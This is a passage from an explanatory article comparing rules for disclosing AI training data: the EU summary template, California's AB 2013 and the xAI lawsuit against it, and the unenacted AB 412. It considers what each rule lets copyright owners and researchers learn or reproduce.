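- **Generated data.** The developer names the general-purpose models that produced it, if those models are on the market.
- **Size.** The developer ticks one of three ranges for each type of content. The middle range for images runs from 1 million to 1 billion, so ImageNet and MONET would get the same tick although one is over 80 times the size of the other.

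Developers don't have to give the proportions of the mixture or list individual works on the form. The Commission argues that a list of works would go beyond the "summary" the Act requires, and that developers are entitled to keep trade secrets. The AI Office, which enforces the rule, won't check whether a developer used a particular work.

Suppose a company scraped a million websites, including the harbour photographer's. The company would list up to 100,000 domains. Her site has only a few dozen pictures, so it almost certainly wouldn't be on the list. If she had posted the picture on Flickr, she would probably find Flickr's domain there, but she couldn't tell from that which of Flickr's billions of photographs the company took. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer owners who ask about unlisted domains.

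Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major developer. The requirement had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

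A published summary can also contain almost no information. Midjourney's description of its public datasets, for example, would fit almost any image model. Developers are supposed to name large public datasets on the form, so if Midjourney used any, its summary is incomplete.

### California's AB 2013

California's law applies more widely but requires less. AB 2013 (text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024) requires anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use to post documentation about its training data before making the system available to Californians. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. Fine-tuning an existing model can count as a substantial modification.

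The law has no size threshold, and its three exemptions cover security tools, aircraft operation and systems made for national defence, but not research. A university that trains a model for a paper and never releases it does not have to post anything, but it probably has to comply if it puts a public demonstration online. It is less clear whether a laboratory that publishes only weights must comply, because the law refers to a "system or service".

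Developers must publish a "high-level summary" that covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected and first used the data, any cleaning, and the use of synthetic data. On copyright, developers only have to say whether the datasets contain protected material or are entirely in the public domain, and almost all developers of web-trained image models would give the same answer.

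The definition of "training" includes testing and validating, so the summary should also cover test data, which could help researchers. If a developer lists COCO as both training and test data, readers know to check whether test images leaked into the training set. A general phrase such as "public internet data" would hide this overlap, and large companies use such phrases. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, including public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data.

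xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is suing to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give up trade secrets. The state replies that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

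In a brief summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), researchers supporting the state warn that undisclosed data can conceal contaminated benchmarks and copyrighted or illegal material. That is true, but a summary as broad as OpenAI's would conceal them too. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest raised the opposite concern, asking where the state's power to demand information ends. The law gives little guidance on either point because it lists topics without saying how specific an answer must be.

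### AB 412 and lists of individual works

A second California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask about their own works. It passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025 and cleared two Senate committees in June 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August, so it never reached a final vote. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms that the legislative session is over, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

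The last version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) would let a copyright owner send a developer the registration numbers of her works. The developer would have 30 days to search its training data and send her a list of the works it had used. The search would have to catch near-copies, such as a cropped or resized photograph. If the developer did not answer, the owner could give it 30 days' notice to comply and then claim $1,000 for each day of delay.

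The bill covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office or in its index, so the harbour photographer would have had to register her picture. It exempted models that universities developed and used solely for non-commercial research, and models trained only on datasets that anyone could get for free. The second exemption would have rewarded laboratories for publishing their data, though it is unclear whether a list of links would have qualified.

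Supporters say that owners can't exercise their rights without knowing what a developer used. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the only way to find out about a specific work is currently to sue, which many artists can't afford. To prove infringement under US law, an owner must show both similarity and that the other side copied the work or at least had access to it. An illustrator who sees a generated picture like her own therefore can't tell whether she has a case. The Concept Art Association, one of the bill's sponsors, says developers would also benefit, because they could reassure owners whose work they hadn't used.

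Opponents say the task is impossible. *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), an article by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation that Techdirt republished, points out that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works. Images on the web may be registered, under a Creative Commons licence or in the public domain, with nothing to distinguish them. Small developers might give up, though large companies could hire compliance staff.

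This is a strong objection to making developers identify every registered work in advance, but a weaker one to the last version, in which the owner identifies the works and the developer searches for them. Searching a few billion images for a match to one picture is routine, as the copy filters for generated samples show. The developer still needs a picture to search with, not just a registration number. The bill let developers ask for information they reasonably needed. Owners didn't have to send a copy good enough for training, but a small version would usually be enough to find a match.

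Other objections remain after the amendments. A developer that was 90 days late with one answer could owe $90,000 even if the owner lost nothing, although the notice period would protect developers that responded promptly. A broad coalition of business groups also feared that the bill would expose confidential data and let people investigate developers before filing a lawsuit. The Judiciary Committee thought federal copyright law probably didn't expressly override the bill, but it couldn't say whether a court would find a less direct conflict.

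The bill may also have encouraged companies to delete their images after training, because developers had to search only the datasets and records they still kept. Once the images were deleted, nobody could rerun the experiment or check the data.

### What a reader could rebuild

For the table, suppose that the harbour laboratory trained a model on 10 million web photographs and 2 million pictures from a stock agency, that every rule applied to it, and that it followed each rule in full but volunteered nothing more.

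| Rule | What another group could rebuild | Could the photographer find her picture? |
|---|---|---|
| OSI definition | A similar training set: the web photographs that are still online, the agency's pictures for a fee, and the same filters | Probably, from the list of public data |
| NeurIPS checklist, 2025 | The method, on other images | No |
| CVPR's rule on datasets | The full set if the paper claims it as a contribution; otherwise only the method | Only if the laboratory publishes the set |
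| EU template | A loose imitation, based on the main public datasets and the largest websites | Only the website's name, if it is large enough |
| AB 2013 | Very little beyond the general kind and amount of data | No |
| AB 412 (not enacted) | Nothing, because only the owners get answers | Yes, if she has registered it and the laboratory has kept its files |

None of these rules guarantees exact reproduction when the images can't be shared. Only the OSI definition, which is voluntary, would give another group a good chance of replicating the model. The two laws now in force mainly serve copyright owners and the public, and neither requires numerical cut-offs like those the LLaDA-Image developers published. A page of such cut-offs would help a group repeat the work more than the whole EU form would.
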